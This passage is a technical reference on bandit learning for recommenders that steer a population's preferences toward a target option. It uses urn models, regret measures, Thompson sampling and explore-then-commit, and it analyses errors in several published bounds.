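The number k is the difference between the two types' chances of adding to the target's support. In the restaurant town it is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

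Now follow two guides that start from the same urn, one using the optimal rule and one still learning. The first gains d_2 + kz on average at its own share z. The second gains R(t) less than that formula gives at its own, usually lower, share. Both urns contain N_0 + t balls, so the expected shares differ by D(t)/(N_0 + t). Subtracting one gain from the other gives

D(t+1) = D(t)·(1 + k/(N_0 + t)) + R(t).

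R(t) is the new loss from the current visitor. The term with k is a further loss from earlier mistakes, which left fewer supporters in the urn. With fewer supporters, the next visitor is less likely to be of type 1, and when k is positive, type 1 visitors add more support than type 2 visitors.

An appendix to *Influencing Bandits* contains the same term in another form. It compares one-step regret with the difference in gains along the two guides' separate paths, and finds that these two quantities differ by the gap in share times an expression that simplifies to k. One-step regret is therefore an upper limit on the loss only if k is zero or negative. In populations A to D, k is 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so one-step regret understates the loss in all four.

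By the recursion, one supporter lost at step s becomes a shortfall of about

((N_0 + T)/(N_0 + s))^k

by step T. With k = 0.5 and ten balls at the start, a supporter lost at step 10 costs about seven supporters by step 1,000. One lost at step 500 costs only 1.4. The sum of one-step regrets counts both losses as 1.

The early loss still shrinks as a share of the urn, because the urn grows faster than the shortfall. A shortfall of one ball among 20 is five percentage points, and seven among 1,010 is 0.7 of a point.

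This changes the meaning of a logarithmic bound. Suppose the one-step regret falls as 1/(N_0 + t), so that its sum grows like the logarithm of time. With the same k and N_0, the results are as follows:

| Visitors | Sum of one-step regrets | Final shortfall | Gap in target share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 18 | 1.8 points |
| 100,000 | 9.2 | 198 | 0.2 points |

The regret doubles while the shortfall becomes eleven times as large. In general, if k is positive, one-step regret can be logarithmic while the shortfall grows like T^k. The gap in share then scales like T^(k−1), which tends to zero if k is below 1. The gap in share is usually more informative than the shortfall, because a ball is a unit of opinion and need not be a person. But an owner who earns money from each unit of support would care about the shortfall itself.

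k equals 1 only if d_1 and d_2 are both zero, i.e. if nobody's reaction ever helps the option they don't already prefer. A ball lost to the first visitor in an urn of ten then leaves the expected share one eleventh lower forever. This is the closest the steering problem comes to the game in which the first move decides everything. If type 2 visitors dislike nearly everything, k is negative, because showing them the rival adds more support for the target than a type 1 visitor would, and early mistakes then partly correct themselves.

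In the fixed urn, mistakes always fade. The optimal rule changes the number of target supporters by d_2 − z(d_1 + d_2) on average, so the recursion becomes

D(t+1) = D(t)·(1 − (d_1 + d_2)/N_0) + R(t).

With ten balls and the restaurant rates, 99% of an existing shortfall is gone after about 90 visitors.

Suppose a guide starts with ten balls, evenly split, and sees 1,000 visitors. It chooses at random for 100 of them and follows the optimal rule for the rest. The random period comes either at the beginning, as it would for a guide that has to learn, or at the end.

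| Urn and random period | Sum of one-step regrets | Final shortfall | Gap in target share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing urn, first 100 visitors | 12.6 | 59 of 1,010 balls | 5.8 points |
| Growing urn, last 100 visitors | 13.8 | 14 of 1,010 balls | 1.4 points |
| Fixed urn, first 100 visitors | 12.7 | 0 of 10 balls | 0 points |
| Fixed urn, last 100 visitors | 13.0 | 2.5 of 10 balls | 25 points |

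One-step regret is about 13 in all four cases. In the growing urn, the guide with slightly lower regret even ends four times as far behind. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that their regret bounds carry over unchanged from one model to the other, but the same bound can accompany a shortfall that keeps growing in the first model and one that disappears in the second. An operator who doesn't know which model describes the population therefore can't infer from the regret whether early experiments will lead to a large shortfall or almost none.

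### Populations that settle at once

Machine-learning researchers came to a related problem from the side of prediction. A traffic app that forecasts a clear road sends drivers to it, and the road fills up. Predictions that change what they predict are called *performative*. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, study a learner who puts a series of predictive models into use and sees how people respond to each. The *performative risk* of a model θ, written PR(θ), is its average loss on the data that people generate once θ is in use. If θ_t is the model in use in period t and θ* is the model with the lowest performative risk, then the *performative regret* is the sum over all periods of

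PR(θ_t) − PR(θ*).

Like policy regret, this measure evaluates the alternative on the population that the alternative would have produced, but the two differ in how the population responds. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the response in the basic framework as "stateless", meaning that the same model always leads to the same population, regardless of what came before.

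The restaurant guide would fit this description if the owner chose a policy once a season and the town's tastes settled well before the season ended. Each policy then has one fixed value, its limiting share:

| Policy | Limiting target share | Regret per season |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 to restaurant 1, type 2 to restaurant 2 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Everyone to restaurant 1 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Everyone to restaurant 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
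| Type 1 to restaurant 2, type 2 to restaurant 1 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

With a fixed urn of ten balls and seasons of several hundred visitors, a bad season adds, to a good approximation, the same regret whether it comes first or last, and has no effect on the next one. This fails for the growing urn, because the town takes longer and longer to settle, eventually longer than any fixed season.

Where the framework does apply, the learner has more information than an ordinary bandit player because it sees a sample of the people who responded as well as a score. It can therefore work out how other models would have performed on those same people. It remains uncertain only about how the population would have changed under the other models. Jagadeesan and colleagues use this to prove a regret bound that depends on how sensitive the population is to the model. As the sensitivity goes to zero, the bound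 falls to about √T, however irregularly the loss varies from one model to the next.

The common practice of retraining a model on the latest data doesn't generally achieve low performative regret. Under suitable conditions it converges to a *stable* model, the best choice for the population it has produced. A different model might do better by producing a different population, but this can't be learned from data on the present one, so Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers.

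A system can reduce performative risk in two ways. It can predict the present population better (learning), or it can move the population to where the system's losses are smaller (steering). Performative regret counts both reductions equally, so an auditor can't tell from a low value whether a platform has learned to predict its users better or changed them.

So far, only the learner has changed the population. In practice a town's tastes also change because of the tourist season or a new chef. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, treat the data in each period as a mixture of two populations, one that responds to the model and one that changes for outside reasons. The best model is then different in each period, so they measure regret against this moving optimum instead of a fixed baseline. For one of their algorithms, and under a convexity assumption that rules out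 misleading local optima, the regret is at most of order

√T·(1 + the total distance the optimum moves).

This bound guarantees that the average regret tends to zero only if the total distance grows more slowly than √T. It is not useful if the optimum keeps moving at a steady pace.

Outside influences aren't always a problem for the learner. In Lee and Zrnic's simulations, they raised regret when they changed unpredictably. The simulations used the credit records of 30,000 people, some of whom adjust their records in response to the scoring model, and measured the regret of retraining against the stable model of each period. When the outside population changed at random every round, regret was lower the faster its share of the mixture shrank, but when that population stayed fixed, regret was lowest if it made up the whole mixture.

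### Tastes that are hard to reverse

Recommenders usually show several items and let the user choose. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, study a system that shows one user a small menu in each round. The user picks an item with probability proportional to its current score, and the scores depend on each item's share of the user's past choices. The system's reward depends on the item chosen, and the rewards can change over time in any way.

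A natural benchmark is the best fixed menu or fixed random mixture of menus. Agarwal and Brown prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against this benchmark, even when given an exact model of how the user's tastes respond.

The proof uses menus of two items. The scores of items b and c each rise as the user chooses that item more often. During the first two thirds of the game, items a and b give high rewards and c gives none. After that, either all rewards drop to zero, or c gives a much higher reward than a and b ever did, b gives none, and every other item gives a negative reward. An algorithm that hasn't offered a and b nearly all the time will have linear regret if all rewards drop to zero. If it has offered them and c becomes the best item, the user has hardly ever chosen c and is unlikely to choose it now, and too little time remains to raise its score. Offering b and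 c from the beginning would have brought less reward at first, but the user would now pick c half the time.

The algorithm has to start forming a taste in the user before it has information about which taste will turn out to be valuable. Better learning can't solve this, because the algorithm already has full information about the user. The steering problem is easier in this respect, since the owner has fixed the target in advance and never has to reconsider it.

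Suppose the owner has a stake in restaurant 1, and the guide steers the restaurant town towards it for 1,000 visitors, starting from ten balls evenly split. Restaurant 1's share reaches 0.77. The owner then sells that stake and buys restaurant 2. In the growing urn, even the best policy for restaurant 2 needs about 4,000 more visitors to bring the town back to an even split.

Agarwal and Brown also rule out a second benchmark, the best pattern of choices that some mixture of menus could produce in a user with a perfectly balanced history. They do so because that pattern may not be sustainable. In their example, a user who often chooses item 1 finds item 2 less attractive, so a system that tried to keep producing an even split between the two would lose the ability to do so.

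They use a weaker benchmark, which includes only patterns of choices that some mixture of menus would produce now, whatever the user has chosen in the past. For example, if all scores are equal and menus have two items, no item can make up more than half of the pattern, because the user is equally likely to choose the other item on the menu. Their algorithm achieves regret of about T^(3/4) against the best of these patterns that is also sufficiently varied. It first keeps the user's history close to balanced while it learns how the scores respond, then uses what it has learned to choose menus. The result requires every item's score to stay above a minimum. It also requires the strong condition that observing the user near a balanced history is enough to predict the user's behaviour everywhere else.

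The paper presents this as an argument for varied recommendations. A system that avoids leading users down "rabbit holes" can keep its regret low because it never reaches a position it can't recover from. But the benchmark is limited as a way to judge a steering system, because it excludes any outcome that depends on first giving the user a particular history. The whole purpose of steering is to produce such a history.

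The problem becomes easier again when users gradually forget their old choices. A follow-up paper, *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024), models users whose preferences depend more on recent choices than on old ones. If the user's effective memory grows more slowly than T, and scores roughly rise with familiarity, an algorithm can achieve sublinear regret against nearly every pattern of choices. For preferences in general, Agarwal and Brown show that even computing the reward of the best self-sustaining pattern is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. They take this as strong evidence that one can't go much beyond the modest benchmark without further assumptions about people.

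### Choosing a measure

All of these measures count only the operator's losses, not the users'. In population C, the optimal steering policy has zero one-step regret and zero final shortfall, although it disappoints most visitors. The serving policy pleases most of them, yet its long-run one-step regret is 0.125 per visitor, as much as the restaurant guide loses by choosing at random in an evenly split town. Using likes as the reward would capture only some of the harm, because a convert's like would still count in full. Showing how users fare requires a separate measure, such as the satisfaction rate under steering and under serving.

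| Measure | What it compares the learner with | What it hides | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regret | The best fixed action, with the learner's own history unchanged | The effect of earlier actions on later rewards | People's responses don't depend on earlier recommendations |
| Policy regret | A fixed alternative and the reactions it would have caused | Better alternatives that change over time | The effects of past actions end or fade quickly |
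| One-step regret | The best recommendation for the population the learner has now | The later cost of early mistakes | Checking whether a learner has found the right rule |
| Final shortfall | The optimal steering policy from the first visitor | Everything that happens before the final date | Judging a campaign with a deadline |
| Performative regret | The best fixed model, on the population it would produce | The time people take to respond, and whether the gain came from learning or steering | The population settles between updates |
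| Regret against a moving optimum | The best model for each period | How good or bad the best achievable result was | Outside events also change the population |
| Agarwal and Brown's benchmark | The best varied pattern of choices available from every history | Gains that depend on first changing the user's tastes | Rewards may change and the operator wants to be able to change course |

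## Learning how people respond while steering them

The owner of the restaurant guide starts without knowing the response rates and has to estimate them from visitors' reactions. Nadkarni and colleagues describe two resulting difficulties. The first is the trade-off between exploration and exploitation found in every bandit problem. The second occurs only in the decreasing-influence model, where opinion becomes harder to change while the owner is still learning the rates, so the owner has to experiment when each reaction has the most influence.

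Hardening makes early mistakes do more damage, but learning still helps. Suppose the guide in the restaurant town starts with ten balls, sees 1,000 visitors and loses support at a constant rate. By the recursion for the final shortfall, the first 100 visitors would account for about a quarter of it, though they are only a tenth of the total. The other three quarters would come from later visitors, who benefit from whatever the guide has learned.

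The owner also doesn't need to know the rates exactly, because the best policy depends only on whether each of the sums b_11 + b_12 and b_21 + b_22 is above 1. In the restaurant town these sums are 1.3 and 0.8, so an owner could misjudge every rate by almost 0.1 and still choose correctly.

### Explore, then commit

The simplest method splits the campaign into two phases. For the first m visitors, the guide picks a restaurant at random, notes each visitor's type and records whether the visitor liked the meal. The guide then estimates the four rates, works out the best policy as if the estimates were exact, and follows that policy for the remaining T − m visitors.

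Nadkarni and colleagues bound the sum of one-step regrets for this method in the symmetric case, where b_11 = b_22 and b_12 = b_21. Both types then have the same gap, Δ = |b_11 + b_12 − 1|, and the bound is

mΔ/2 + (T − m)·Δ·e^(−mΔ²/8).

The first term is the cost of exploring, since half of the random recommendations are wrong and each wrong one loses Δ of a supporter on average. The second is the cost of committing to the wrong rule, multiplied by an upper limit on the chance of doing so. With m = 8 ln T/Δ², that chance is at most 1/T, and the bound becomes (4/Δ)·ln T plus a remainder smaller than Δ. (The paper gives the remainder as of order 1/T. It is actually of constant order, which doesn't affect the logarithmic growth.)

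With b_11 = b_22 = 0.9, b_12 = b_21 = 0.7 and T = 1,000, the gap is 0.6, so exploration lasts about 154 visitors and loses about 46 supporters. The risk of committing to the wrong recommendation adds about 0.5, so the bound is about 47 lost supporters. A guide that recommended restaurants at random to all 1,000 visitors would lose 300. In a growing urn that starts with ten balls, evenly split, the 154 random recommendations lead to a final shortfall of about 79 balls out of 1,010. In a fixed urn of ten balls, the shortfall is almost zero by the end.

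The bound is loose. If the guide tried each restaurant exactly ten times on each type, using 40 visitors in all, the chance of choosing the wrong rule for a given type would be at most 0.2%, by direct calculation. The expected regret would then be about 13.

The larger difficulty is choosing m, because the formula requires T and Δ, and Δ depends on the rates the owner is trying to learn. If the owner plans for a gap of 0.6 and the true gap is 0.2, the bound is 94, while random recommendations throughout would lose 100. The guarantee is then almost useless, although the method would probably do better than the bound.

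The proof also mistakenly assumes about m/2 trials of each type 1 rate, although only type 1 visitors can supply them. The constant in the exponent is loose enough to absorb the error, roughly, as long as each type makes up at least a quarter of the visitors during exploration. Nadkarni and colleagues found no bound for unequal rates and leave the best m as an open question.

### Thompson sampling

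Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, can be run without knowing T or Δ. It combines exploration with exploitation, exploring less as its estimates become more certain.

For each of the four rates, the guide keeps a probability distribution that represents what the rate might be. At the start every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After s likes and f dislikes the distribution is Beta(s + 1, f + 1), a curve on the same interval with its mean at (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), which gets narrower as the trials accumulate. When a type 1 visitor arrives, the guide

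1. draws one random value for b_11 and one for b_12 from their current distributions;
2. recommends restaurant 1 if the two values add up to more than 1, and restaurant 2 otherwise;
3. adds the visitor's like or dislike to the counts for the restaurant it recommended.

For a type 2 visitor it does the same with b_21 and b_22.

Suppose ten type 1 visitors have gone to restaurant 1, nine of them liked it, and none has yet gone to restaurant 2. The distribution for b_11 is Beta(10, 2), and the distribution for b_12 is still uniform. The two draws add up to less than 1 with probability 1/6. This is the probability, given the evidence so far, that restaurant 2 is the better choice, and the guide sends the next type 1 visitor there with that probability. If ten type 1 visitors then try restaurant 2 and four like it, the probability falls to about 7%.

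Nadkarni and colleagues compared the two methods in simulations of populations A to D and of the symmetric example above, averaging 1,000 runs of 1,000 visitors each. Thompson sampling ended with a higher target share and lower regret in every case, even though the comparison gave explore-then-commit an advantage. The researchers tried every possible value of m and plotted the one that gave the highest final share, whereas a real owner has only one town and can't choose m in hindsight. The simulated visitors behaved exactly as the model assumes, so the results don't test whether either method would work on people.

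### A gap in the published proof

Nadkarni and colleagues also state a logarithmic bound for Thompson sampling with any response rates:

((z*)²/4)·[1/(f_1(1 − f_1)Δ_1) + 1/(f_2(1 − f_2)Δ_2)]·ln T.

Here z* is the limiting target share under the best policy, f_1 is the fraction of type 1 visitors to whom the guide shows option 1, and f_2 is the fraction of type 2 visitors to whom it shows option 2. The proof treats both fractions as constants strictly between 0 and 1.

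That can't be right for a learner that succeeds. If f_1 stays at 0.9 in the restaurant town, the guide sends a tenth of type 1 visitors to the wrong restaurant forever, and its regret grows in proportion to T. If the guide converges on the right restaurant, f_1 tends to 1, and the factor 1/(1 − f_1) grows without limit.

The proof needs both options to receive constant fractions of the trials because it uses Chebyshev's inequality to bound the chance of a wrong recommendation. By this inequality, a random quantity strays from its mean by more than Δ with probability at most its variance divided by Δ². The variance of the two draws is at most about (1/n_1 + 1/n_2)/4, where n_1 and n_2 are the numbers of trials of the two options. If both grow in proportion to t, the bound on the chance of an error falls like 1/t, and its sum grows like ln T. But a learner with logarithmic regret has tried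 the worse option only about ln t times, so the bound falls only like 1/ln t, and its sum grows almost as fast as T.

### Two ordinary bandits

The conclusion still holds, and this reference gives its own, simpler argument for it, which does not appear in *Influencing Bandits*. A recommendation counts as a success if the visitor's reaction adds a target supporter (in the growing urn), or gains or keeps one (in the fixed urn). For a type 1 visitor, option 1 succeeds with probability b_11 and option 2 with probability 1 − b_12. For a type 2 visitor, the probabilities are b_21 and 1 − b_22.

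These four numbers don't change over time, so the two types are ordinary two-armed bandits, with gaps Δ_1 and Δ_2 between their arms. The changing population determines only which of the two bandits the guide plays next. The guide's choices affect how often each type turns up, but the analysis still holds because the regret from the first n visitors of a type depends only on what the guide showed those visitors and how they reacted, and n can't exceed T.

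The algorithm of Nadkarni and colleagues is also equivalent to standard Thompson sampling. It checks whether the draws for b_11 and b_12 add up to more than 1, which is the same as checking whether the draw for b_11 is larger than 1 minus the draw for b_12. If a quantity has a Beta(a, b) distribution, 1 minus that quantity has a Beta(b, a) distribution, which is what the standard algorithm would use for the success rate of option 2. Existing theorems therefore apply to each type unchanged.

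Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, gave the first proof that Thompson sampling has logarithmic regret. A sharper version followed a year later. For two arms with success rates μ* (the better) and μ, Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved that the expected regret is at most

(1 + ε)·(μ* − μ)·ln T / d(μ, μ*) + a constant of order 1/ε²,

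for any ε between 0 and 1, where

d(μ, μ*) = μ·ln(μ/μ*) + (1 − μ)·ln((1 − μ)/(1 − μ*)).

The quantity d measures how quickly we can tell from trials of the worse arm that its success rate isn't μ*. The proof avoids the problem above because the chance of a misleading draw falls exponentially with the number of trials, much faster than the bound from Chebyshev's inequality. About (ln T)/d trials are enough to make high draws for the worse arm rare. Low draws for the better arm can also keep the guide away from it. Agrawal and Goyal show that the chance of playing the worse arm is at most a multiple of the chance of playing the better one, and that this multiple shrinks exponentially with the number of plays of the better arm.

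In the symmetric example at T = 1,000, the leading terms (with ε = 0) are 4.0 for type 1 and 5.2 for type 2, or about 9 together, compared with 46 for explore-then-commit. In the restaurant town, the terms for the two types are 6.7 and 15.1. Type 2 visitors are harder to learn about there because their success rates, 0.2 and 0.4, are closer together. These figures describe how regret grows with T, but they aren't guarantees for a campaign of 1,000 visitors, because the theorem leaves the constant unspecified.

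A lower bound by Lai and Robbins implies that no algorithm that works well in every town can have a smaller leading term. *Thompson Sampling* (2012) was written to match this bound for success-or-failure rewards. If a type's two rates add up to almost 1, the logarithmic bound becomes very large, because the guide needs many trials to tell which option is better. But each mistake then adds little regret, and a second theorem by Agrawal and Goyal limits the total to about √(T ln T) however small the gap.

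The reduction also gives a general bound for explore-then-commit, which had none. The guide counts its experiments separately for each visitor type and tries each option n times on visitors of type i before committing to one for that type. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far averages stray from their expected values, the chance of a wrong choice is at most e^(−nΔ_i²). With n = ln T/Δ_i², the regret for that type is at most about ln T/Δ_i + Δ_i, whatever the rates. In the symmetric example, this means 20 trials of each option on each type and a total bound of about 24, roughly half the published one. The owner still has to know T and the gaps in advance.

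Visitors may leave star ratings instead of likes or dislikes. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the usual adjustment, which is to rescale the rating to a number r between 0 and 1 and then record a success with probability r. The reduction still works if a rating shifts opinion in proportion to r.

Learning is the easier part of the steering problem, as long as the guide sees each visitor's type and the response rates stay fixed. The growing urn doesn't make those rates harder to estimate, and old data remain useful after the population changes. The urn still affects the final shortfall, which can grow much faster than the regret.

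### When the response rates drift

Visitors' preferences may change, for example if restaurant 2 hires a better chef or type 1 visitors lose interest in restaurant 1. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, prove that after such a change, the regret of a policy that doesn't adapt grows in proportion to time. They also prove that no fixed rate of exploration does well both when preferences are stable and when they change.

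Older methods cope with drift in preferences by gradually discounting all past observations or dropping the oldest ones. This wastes information if only some preferences have changed. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's algorithm instead compares each prediction error with the user's running average. If the error is unusually large, the algorithm increases its uncertainty estimate for only the features involved in that prediction. They tested it on choosing among the responses of 21 language models for 1,500 people, using real ratings with artificial shifts in preference. With moderate drift, it scored 4.0 points higher than a greedy method that always chooses the response with the best predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate. With stable preferences, it did about as well as the greedy method.

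The restaurant guide could use the same idea by widening only the distribution that produced the surprise. However, it can detect errors only for options it still shows. Suppose the guide has learned to send type 1 visitors to restaurant 1, and their probability of liking restaurant 2 then falls from 0.4 to zero. Restaurant 2 is now the better recommendation for the owner, since every type 1 visitor would dislike it, but the guide can't learn this from reactions to restaurant 1. It would have to keep trying restaurant 2, which Thompson sampling does less and less often.

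### When the guide misreads types

The reduction also fails if the guide often gets visitors' types wrong. Suppose it mislabels 30% of each type in the restaurant town. Some of the visitors it labels type 2 are then really type 1, and their proportion rises with the target share. In an evenly split town, showing a visitor labelled type 2 restaurant 1 helps the target with probability 0.41, compared with 0.46 for restaurant 2. Once the target share passes 0.61, restaurant 1 becomes the better choice for these visitors, although no response rate has changed, so the guide's early data favour the wrong restaurant.

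Following the labels gives a target share of 0.64, and sending everyone to restaurant 1 gives 0.67. Correct labels would raise the share to 0.80. Most of the loss therefore comes from not knowing who the visitors are, and learning the response rates better can't recover it.

*Online learning in bandits with predicted context* (Guo, Xu and Murphy, 2023) studies the same difficulty for contexts that are numbers, such as a stress level that software infers from a wearable sensor. If the errors in the context don't shrink over time, standard algorithms estimate the wrong relationship between context and reward, and their regret generally grows in proportion to T. The usual statistical correction for measurement error isn't enough, because the algorithm also uses the faulty readings to choose its actions. The paper's method therefore also reweights the observations by how likely the algorithm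 was to choose each action. It achieves regret of about T^(2/3), given an estimate of the error's variance and some further conditions.

Jose and Moothedath (2024), in *Thompson Sampling for Stochastic Bandits with Noisy Contexts*, adapt Thompson sampling to noisy contexts and obtain regret of about √T relative to an oracle that knows the reward model and the noise level. Regret is lower if the learner finds out the true context after the reward. The guide could do this by asking visitors afterwards which restaurant they prefer.

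### Visitors who disguise their type

If the guide asks visitors for their type, some may have a reason to lie. *Truthful mechanisms for linear bandit games with private contexts* (Hu and Duan, 2025) studies users who know the algorithm and report whatever type gives them the best expected result. Upper-confidence-bound algorithms are easy to manipulate because users can predict which report leads to which option. Thompson sampling is less predictable, but in the worst case false reports can still make it settle on the wrong option for some users, which makes regret proportional to T.

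Hu and Duan fix Thompson sampling by changing its choice probabilities as little as possible while ensuring that no type expects to gain from a false report. This brings the regret back to order ln T. A version of explore-then-commit that ignores reports also protects against lying, but its regret is about T^(2/3). The steering version described above lacks this protection because it treats the two types differently after exploring.

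In Hu and Duan's model, the operator wants each user to get the best option, so users' incentive to lie comes from the operator's need to experiment. A steering operator's goals can still conflict with users' goals after the learning is over. In populations A, B and C, a visitor gains nothing by lying once the guide has found the best steering policy. But in population D, a type 1 visitor who claims to be type 2 gets restaurant 1 instead of restaurant 2, which raises their chance of liking the meal from 10% to 70%.

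If all type 1 visitors do this and type 2 visitors stay honest, the guide ends up recommending restaurant 1 to everyone. The target share tends to 0.67 instead of 0.86, and long-run satisfaction rises from 17% to 67%. But lying protects visitors only while the owner uses their reports. If the owner ignores the reports and sends everyone to restaurant 2, the target share tends to 0.80 and satisfaction falls to 20%.

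### When types are hidden

Nadkarni and colleagues leave the case of invisible types to future work, noting that many recommenders have no estimate of their population's composition. With hidden types, the guide faces one bandit instead of two. The chance that a visitor likes option j is

z·b_1j + (1 − z)·b_2j,

which changes as the target share changes. An ordinary algorithm averages reactions from different stages of the campaign as if they came from the same population.

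In the growing urn, an owner who knows the starting urn can calculate the share z at every step without seeing anyone's type, because the colour of each new ball depends only on which option the guide showed and whether the visitor liked it. The owner can then use z as the context and estimate the rates from how the frequency of likes changes with z. This works only while z is moving, because once it has nearly settled, many combinations of rates fit the data equally well. In the fixed urn, the owner can't calculate z this way, because whether a ball changes colour depends on the visitor's type.

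In *Adaptive Exploration for Latent-State Bandits*, Jin, Hung and colleagues (2026) simulate a learner whose rewards depend on a hidden state. Their main test had two options, ten states and 20,000 rounds, and the state stayed the same from one round to the next with probability 0.99. Compared with a player who could see the state, Thompson sampling had a regret of 5,037, worse than playing the best single option throughout (4,451). Their own method, which occasionally tries both options in quick succession and uses the pair of rewards as an indicator of the current state, had a regret of 708.

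That result depends on rewards with very little noise, a standard deviation of 0.01. A single like or dislike is far noisier, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.5 in most of the cases considered here. At that noise level, the regret of the fingerprint method rose to 4,118, while simply discounting old observations gave a regret of 1,871. The hidden state in these simulations also changes regardless of what the learner does, whereas in the steering model it changes because of what the guide recommends. Each new visitor's type in the steering model is a fresh draw, so the last visitor's reaction helps the learner estimate z but gives no further information about the next visitor.

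Hidden types are easier to handle if the same people keep coming back, since the guide can work out a person's type from several reactions. *Latent Preference Bandits* (Mwai, Carlsson and Johansson, 2025) shows that, for ordinary recommendation, the learner needs to know in advance only how each type ranks the options, not how much it likes each one. The algorithm draws a type at random according to its current beliefs about the person, shows that type's favourite option and updates its beliefs from the rating. In simulations it performed about as well as an algorithm that knew every type's full reward distribution, and better when people of the same type used different rating scales.

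To steer people, an operator has to know how often they like each option, not just how they rank the options. Type 1 users in populations A and C both prefer option 1, but the best steering policy shows option 1 to those in A, who like options 1 and 2 at rates of 0.9 and 0.4, and option 2 to those in C, whose rates are 0.7 and 0.1. Differences in how generously people rate things, which Mwai and colleagues can ignore, could therefore change which option the operator should show. Steering may also change a returning visitor's type between visits, so their earlier reactions may no longer reflect their preference.

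## Populations that reinforce their own choices

In the two-option model of Nadkarni and colleagues, a dislike of one option helps the other, so the starting share has no lasting effect. If only likes count, nothing pushes opinion back, and the tastes of a few early visitors can decide what everyone wants later. Most research on such populations concerns operators who shift people's preferences to get as many likes as possible. An operator with a fixed target can use the same mechanism.

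### Likes that bring in similar visitors

Shah and colleagues model a platform that can't see its users' types. Let N_a be the number of likes option a has had so far, plus a starting value for its initial popularity. With m options, the next visitor prefers option a with probability

N_a^α / (N_1^α + N_2^α + … + N_m^α).

A visitor shown option a likes it with probability μ_a if they prefer it, and never likes it otherwise. Each like raises N_a by one, while a dislike changes nothing. With α = 1, this is an urn that gains a ball only after a like.

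The power α measures the strength of the reinforcement. If restaurant 1 is three times as popular as restaurant 2, the next visitor prefers restaurant 1 with probability 0.63 when α is 0.5, 0.75 when α is 1, and 0.90 when α is 2.

Even the oracle that always shows the best option loses some likes, because early visitors may want something else. Compared with a town where everyone prefers the best option from the start, it loses on the order of T^(1−α) likes when the power α is below 1, ln T when α is 1, and a constant number when α is above 1. Regret here is the number of likes a learner loses beyond the oracle's loss.

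### How UCB loses the best option

In this model, a dislike of restaurant 1 can mean that the meal was bad or that the visitor wanted restaurant 2, but the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule counts both as evidence against restaurant 1. It then shows restaurant 2 more often, so restaurant 2 gets more likes and attracts more people who prefer it. This makes the next trial of restaurant 1 less likely to succeed than the last.

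Shah and colleagues prove that, with positive probability, the best option never gets a like. The time UCB waits before trying the option again grows exponentially with the number of failed trials, and so does the rival's popularity.

Suppose the like rates are those in their simulations, μ_1 = 0.5 and μ_2 = 0.3, with α = 1 and one ball for each restaurant at the start. If the guide tries restaurant 1 when restaurant 2 has 3 likes, then 30, then 300, and so on, the chance of a like is 10% on the first trial, 1.6% on the second and 0.17% on the third. Over infinitely many trials, the chance that restaurant 1 never gets a like is 88%.

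This can happen at every positive power, so UCB's expected regret grows in proportion to T however weak the reinforcement is. In an ordinary bandit, each arm's chance of success stays the same from trial to trial, and UCB eventually corrects a bad start.

Exploring at random for longer doesn't solve the problem. While a guide recommends restaurants at random, one can get ahead by luck and attract its own supporters. At powers above 1, there is a positive probability that the best option gets only a few likes, however long the random phase lasts.

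| Power α | Published lower bound for any learner | UCB | Random exploration, then commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no reinforcement) | ln T | ln T | ln T |
| Between 0 and 1 | T^(1−α)·(ln T)^α | T | at least T^(1−α)·(ln T)^(α/(1−α)) |
| 1 | (ln T)² | T | at least a fixed power of T |
| Above 1 | (ln T)^α | T | T |

The case α = 1 shows where the lower bounds come from. A learner needs about ln T likes on each option to be sure enough which is best. Those likes are permanent, so even if the learner then shows only the best option, a fraction of about (ln T)/t of visitors at time t still want something else. Over all T visitors, this adds up to about (ln T)² people who want an inferior option.

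A good learner loses more likes when reinforcement is weak than when it is strong, because the population takes longer to shift toward the best option. With a million visitors and ignoring constants, the bound on this loss is about 3,700 likes at α = 0.5 and about 190 at α = 1.

### Balanced exploration

Shah and colleagues' remedy is to keep the options equally popular while learning about them. Their algorithm, Balanced Exploration, works as follows:

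1. Set a quota of n = w·ln T likes, where w grows very slowly with T (for example, w = ln ln T).
2. Show each visitor the option with the fewest likes so far, until every option has n likes.
3. Pick the option that needed the fewest showings to reach its quota.
4. Show that option to everyone from then on.

When the options are about equally popular, each has about the same chance of being shown to a visitor who prefers it, so the number of showings an option needs depends almost entirely on its quality. An option that does badly early on gets more showings, in case its poor results were bad luck. The operator has to know T but not α.

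The simulations used w = 2 ln ln T, which makes the quota about 48 likes for 30,000 visitors. With the like rates above, restaurant 1 needs about 190 showings and restaurant 2 about 320, so exploration takes about 510 visitors. If the guide then picks restaurant 1, as it nearly always will, it finishes about 430 likes behind the oracle's total of nearly 15,000. A guide that gets stuck on restaurant 2 finishes about 6,000 behind.

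The regret of Balanced Exploration matches the lower bounds for powers α up to 1, apart from the slowly growing factor w. For powers above 1, its regret is below the published lower bound, so that bound must be wrong. Suppose two options have n likes each and the guide then shows only the better one. The chance that a visitor wants the other falls as (n/N)^α, where N is the better option's popularity. The guide therefore loses only about n/(α − 1) likes over the rest of the campaign. Total regret is then of order w·ln T, which is eventually smaller than (ln T)^α. The published proof derives the bound for α = 1 and extends it to higher powers, where it overestimates the losses late in the campaign.

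A variant drops weak options during exploration and removes the factor w, but it requires α and the initial popularities as inputs. In the simulations, its performance depended heavily on the width of its confidence margins, while the plain version was less sensitive to its settings. Random exploration did about as badly as UCB even at α = 1, where the theory does not establish whether its regret is linear.

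### Paying people to try an option

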